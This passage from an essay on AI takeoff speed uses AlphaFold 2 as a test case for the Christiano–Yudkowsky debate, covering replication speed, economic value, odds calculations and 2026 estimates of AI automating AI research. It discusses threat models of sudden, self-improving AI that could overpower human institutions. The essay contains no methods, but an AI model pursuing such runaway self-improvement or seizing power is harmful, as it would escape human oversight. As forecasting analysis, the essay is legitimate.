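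Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in November 2021 about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from much less play than its predecessors. Christiano replied that few people had tried hard on that benchmark. He added that if DeepMind had put in at least as much effort in 2020 and made no significant progress, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of a big advance. AlphaFold 2 isn't the kind of surprise he described, because no academic group that had stalled on proteins was known to have made an effort on DeepMind's scale. But it does suggest that the number of researchers in a field is a poor guide to whether one laboratory can jump ahead.

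### How quickly others caught up

RoseTTAFold, a system from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within eight months. It appeared in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. But Baker's group had seen DeepMind outline its design at the CASP14 conference, so the eight months show how fast a strong group could follow an example. AlQuraishi argued that a fairer measure of academic progress was the improvement in the Baker group's own entries between CASP13 and CASP14, and that even this owed a great deal to AlphaFold 1. He estimated that academics would have needed at least five or six years without AlphaFold 2 to copy.

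Once DeepMind released its code, most groups had little reason to compete with it. DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, where most entrants used AlphaFold 2 or tools that included it. That year AlQuraishi's group and its collaborators released OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2 that they had trained from scratch to about the same accuracy.

DeepMind's next system, AlphaFold 3, is a better test because DeepMind published a description in May 2024 but at first withheld the code. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including DNA and drugs. Two outside teams released systems of similar accuracy, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, before the end of the year, and by late 2025 there were several open alternatives.

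The speed of this copying shows that DeepMind's lead was short once others knew the design. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that DeepMind alone could build things that complicated "without a prior example", because all of these followers had AlphaFold 2 as an example.

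## Did the jump in accuracy bring a jump in value, and what follows for takeoff?

AlphaFold 2's usefulness matters more to Christiano's case than how quickly other laboratories copied it, because his test for slow takeoff depends on world output. Late in their first conversation, he and Yudkowsky argued briefly about whether AlphaFold 2 counted by that measure.

### The exchange about value

Yudkowsky had already written in his running comments on the essay that AlphaFold 1 foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but that only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's shape. Neither had much effect on the real world, he thought, because bureaucracy rather than technology limits how quickly new medicines arrive. He expected this to continue until an AI was powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy.

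That evening Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for a precedent. He argued that if AI could leap from modest effects to overwhelming power, there should already be smaller cases of "weird powerful prototypes" that went straight from doing nothing to doing something important. Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 had fulfilled that prediction, or whether Christiano would say no because it hadn't doubled GDP. Christiano replied that he had "no idea what AlphaFold 2 is good for" or how many people worked on the problem. He guessed that AlphaFold 2's value was "pretty small".

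Christiano then said he would be surprised if $X of research produced something worth far more than $X. He would not be surprised if it produced much less than $X, or even ten times $X if somebody had picked the case because it worked well. In the comments under the transcript, he and Yudkowsky discussed specific amounts. Christiano would not be much surprised if a technology that cost $1 billion a year to develop jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year in profit, but he said it would be crazy if somebody spent $1 billion and then brought in $100 billion a year.

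AlphaFold 2 would therefore have to be enormously valuable to count against Christiano. But a low value would not count against Yudkowsky. By the end of the conversation, Christiano had concluded that Yudkowsky didn't really expect a model to come out of nowhere and earn a lot of money, even if one could come out of nowhere and end the world, because regulation and general sluggishness would block the earnings. Christiano complained that this removed most of the easy ways to test their views against each other, since money was their only general measure of whether something was a big deal.

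Christiano conceded more about the technical jump ten days later. In *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, a transcript of a discussion that included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he said that he would be increasingly surprised if one clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had easily beaten that. He read the original paper as showing that it was worth about 100 times the computing for English-to-German translation and about 10 times for English-to-French. He didn't expect more wins that big. When Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 was another, Christiano said that it counted and was "probably if anything a bigger multiplier", though he was unsure how many people had worked on the systems it beat.

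So he accepted that AlphaFold 2 was a large jump in performance, and his doubts were about how crowded the field had been and how much the jump was worth. But one reader of the first transcript, who listed eight of Yudkowsky's examples, from the first humans to GPT-3, thought it was "debatable" whether AlphaFold 2 was a break in progress.

Christiano also predicted how future arguments of this kind would go. He said that no measure people were already tracking would jump, and that Yudkowsky would instead point to new applications nobody had considered, which Christiano would say weren't valuable. AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for him because biologists were already tracking CASP scores. His reply about value still applies, but he and Yudkowsky did not test it.

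### What AlphaFold 2 has been worth

Scientists have certainly used AlphaFold 2. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put its predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins into a free database, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on it. But the size of the database and the prize don't show that laboratories got more done.

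The economists Mohnen and Gans looked for such an effect across 530,495 proteins. They found that laboratories' total deposits of measured structures rose by 41%, while follow-up deposits, for proteins that already had a structure, rose by 64%. Deposits of first structures must therefore have risen by less than 41%, if they rose at all.

This result complicates Yudkowsky's remark about replacing other methods, because deposits should have fallen if predictions mainly replaced measurements. Good predictions seem instead to make the next experiment easier, as one did with Lupas's membrane protein. That is a real gain, but structures are an intermediate product, so having more of them doesn't automatically lead to more treatments.

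A rough calculation shows how AlphaFold 2 might do on Christiano's standard. The American operators of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, have put the average cost of replacing one at about $100,000. Suppose that AlphaFold 2 cost $50 million to develop. To be worth ten times that, it would need to have saved biologists the equivalent of

$500 million ÷ $100,000 = 5,000 measured structures

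This is about 2% of the more than 200,000 structures in the archive, and AlphaFold 2 may well have done that much. Applying the same method to all 200 million predictions in the database, at $100,000 each, gives an absurd total of $20 trillion, because nobody would have paid to measure most of those proteins and a prediction is less reliable than a measurement.

Any such figure should also count only what AlphaFold 2 added. If other groups would have reached the same accuracy five years later, its value is that of having the structures five years early. Christiano had this in mind when he said that a DeepMind demonstration worth, say, ten times DeepMind's research costs would favour Yudkowsky's view. He would even have counted one worth about as much as everything DeepMind had ever spent on research, provided the accounting was careful and Google's other AI laboratory, Brain, couldn't have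 done the same. That is still a far higher bar than ten times the cost of one project, since DeepMind was spending hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

Revenue is a poor measure of AlphaFold 2's value. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that a company can earn much less from a technology than the value it creates, and DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2's code and predictions away. The closest thing to a commercial test is Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet set up in 2021 to build on the work. In January 2024 it announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million upfront and could pay nearly $3 billion more if the projects reach their goals. The drug companies were also paying for newer systems and the staff's expertise, so not all of that money can be credited to AlphaFold 2.

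Any effect on new drugs will take longer still to appear. A drug commonly takes ten years or more to go from idea to approval, and knowing the target protein's shape helps mainly at the start. Yudkowsky was right that better design tools run into delays later in development. But he blamed bureaucracy for nearly all of the delay, though much of a clinical trial is spent finding out whether the drug works, which researchers can't learn from a predicted structure.

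Christiano's guess was probably too low if he meant the value to biology, but it holds up well as a statement about the world economy. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so even if AlphaFold 2 were worth $50 billion, a hundred times the figure above, that would be less than 0.05% of one year's output. The jump in accuracy has not brought the kind of jump his test measures.

### How much can one surprise prove?

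Even if AlphaFold 2 was a surprising jump, it is one event, and Yudkowsky picked it after it had happened. Christiano wrote in the comments that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as machine-learning papers with surprisingly large effects, but that he saw more evidence against it. To settle the matter, he suggested taking a batch of questions on which Yudkowsky gave "something crazy" a 20% chance and Christiano gave it 5%.

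These odds are only an illustration, but they show how the evidence would add up. If a crazy thing happens, Yudkowsky gave it four times the probability that Christiano did, so the odds move 4 to 1 in his favour. If nothing happens, Christiano gains a little, because he gave that outcome 95% and Yudkowsky gave it 80%, a ratio of about 1.19. It takes about eight uneventful cases to cancel one jump. For *k* jumps in 20 independent cases, the odds in Yudkowsky's favour are

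(0.20 ÷ 0.05)<sup>k</sup> × (0.80 ÷ 0.95)<sup>20 − k</sup>

| Jumps in 20 cases | Whom the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | Christiano, about 31 to 1 |
| 1 | Christiano, about 6.5 to 1 |
| 2 | Christiano, about 1.4 to 1 |
| 3 | Yudkowsky, about 3.4 to 1 |
| 4 | Yudkowsky, about 16 to 1 |

AlphaFold 2 alone favours Yudkowsky by 4 to 1. If we also count 19 comparable fields where nothing dramatic happened, the combined evidence favours Christiano. If we then add three more jumps, it strongly favours Yudkowsky. The answer therefore depends on which other cases should be counted, and neither man listed them in advance.

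Christiano made the same complaint in November 2021 about EfficientZero, the Atari-playing program. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, he said Yudkowsky couldn't win much by citing isolated events to which Christiano would have given perhaps a 10% chance. Yudkowsky would also have to show that he could give such events a higher chance without making worse predictions about the other 90% of cases, the "boring stuff".

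Christiano discounted EfficientZero as evidence partly because few people had tried hard on that benchmark and little money depended on it. Yudkowsky reasonably replied that most of the smooth trends that seemed to support Christiano were also in fields that earned little, so by the same rule they shouldn't count for much either. A gradualist who excludes AlphaFold 2 because protein prediction was a small field also has to exclude small fields where progress was smooth, which would leave far fewer than 20 cases.

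Where one draws the line for a jump also changes the result by a factor of nearly five. AlphaFold 2 came three to five years early on the best-supported trend and about 12 years early on another defensible scale. If it counts as a jump, it moves the odds 4 to 1 towards Yudkowsky; if it doesn't, it moves them 1.19 to 1 towards Christiano.

The two men discussed one case in advance, which avoids the problem of hindsight. In September 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would fit his picture of the future better if it came before AI had greatly raised economic growth. Christiano and colleagues record that Christiano gave a one in three chance to an automated proof before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave about 65% to a proof before the end of the world if the end was relatively far off, and 40%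 if it was only about five years away.

A proof made with AI came in November 2026, when world economic growth was far below 7%. Taken at face value, the numbers favour Yudkowsky by between 1.2 to 1 and 2 to 1. The evidence is weak because the two men were estimating slightly different things and Christiano said at the time that such a proof would not surprise him much. But like AlphaFold 2, the proof shows that AI can do something very impressive long before it transforms the economy.

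### How far the analogy goes

AlphaFold 2 lacks the two properties on which Yudkowsky's argument for fast takeoff mainly depends. It is narrow, whereas the AI he fears can master many fields at once, as humans did. It also doesn't improve itself, since even perfect predictions would not help it design AlphaFold 3, so it could not set off the kind of feedback that makes a nuclear pile run away.

The size of the field is another difference. In the November conversation, Christiano ranked areas of AI by how crowded they were, from EfficientZero's benchmark to computer vision in 2021. He expected any work close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of them, and agreed that his view depended on this assumption. He said that a big application from clever insights in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge it, and that the bigger the application, the more surprised he would be.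 AlphaFold 2 partly fits that description. Structure prediction was crowded by academic standards but had very little money by AI industry standards, and the application has been important to biology but not big in Christiano's sense.

Yudkowsky argued that a crowded industry can still be surprised, because the approach that turns out to matter may be neglected even when the field as a whole is well funded. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of that size was building a similar system. On this view, trillions of dollars of investment in AI would not guarantee that anybody had already tried the decisive idea. AlphaFold 2 supports his argument to the extent that DeepMind found a much better design than any of the field's specialists had.

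Cotra offered a gradualist reading of the Wright brothers, in which the first flight did not transform travel and aircraft became important only after decades of investment. Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, rather than on the height that somebody has flown. AlphaFold 2's history so far fits Cotra's account quite well, since the prototype was a startling success and the practical benefits have come gradually.

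Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why other technologies should be much evidence about AI at all. He argued that whether an algorithm can reason as well as a human scientist without enormous computing power is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on how steadily ships or bridges grew. Carl Shulman replied that past technologies, including past computer science, show how rarely a single idea produces a massive leap with no cruder predecessors. He expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI was improving AI. But a fast takeoff caused by one secret algorithm would require a rare leap just as that acceleration began, and he thought this coincidence should greatly lower its probability.

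AlphaFold 2 should reduce Shulman's penalty a little. It shows that a closely watched laboratory can make a large leap in a long-running contest with modern machine learning. It doesn't show that such leaps are common or that one is likely at the critical moment, and it did have a cruder predecessor in AlphaFold 1.

AlphaFold 2 is better evidence for Yudkowsky's narrower point that a precursor's effects need not be proportional to its ability. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 1 had already achieved more than half of AlphaFold 2's gain over random predictions. But it was less than half as useful to a laboratory that needed the positions of atoms, because a predicted structure with roughly the right fold often isn't accurate enough. Usefulness can rise sharply when accuracy crosses the level a task requires, even if accuracy rises steadily.

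Yudkowsky told a story about cheetahs to show why investors might miss such a threshold. In it, an investor breeds animals for speed and can copy ideas from any other species. The investor would study falcons rather than early humans, because intelligence didn't help humans go fast until they had enough of it to build engines. Investors in AI could miss a threshold in the same way if the most general systems look unimpressive on every profitable task until late in their development.

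Christiano objected that humans are good at breeding animals, so somebody trying to make faster cheetahs would have found human intelligence useful well before anyone could build a car. His point was that a partly developed general AI should already help with the work people are doing, including improving AI. AlphaFold 2 can't settle this, since neither version of AlphaFold was general. Seeing whether AI speeds up AI research gradually or all at once would settle it.

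### When AI helps to build AI

Yudkowsky had asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether systems that could "write asteroid games and solve protein folding" were the precursors that Christiano required before an explosion of AI ability. Christiano said no. He meant an AI that made humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, after accounting for all the real bottlenecks. AI might then double the pace of research again in another six months, and once more in the three months after that.

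Companies began to publish estimates of this in 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures who leads the work, not how fast it gets done. If the AI's 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. That is well short of Christiano's doubling, although AI might also add experiments that people would never have had time to run.

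Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

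These reports describe the intermediate stage that Christiano expected, in which AI does part of the research before it can do all of it. They don't show how long that stage will last. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be steep, and Yudkowsky's objection was that partial automation might give very little warning, not that it was impossible.
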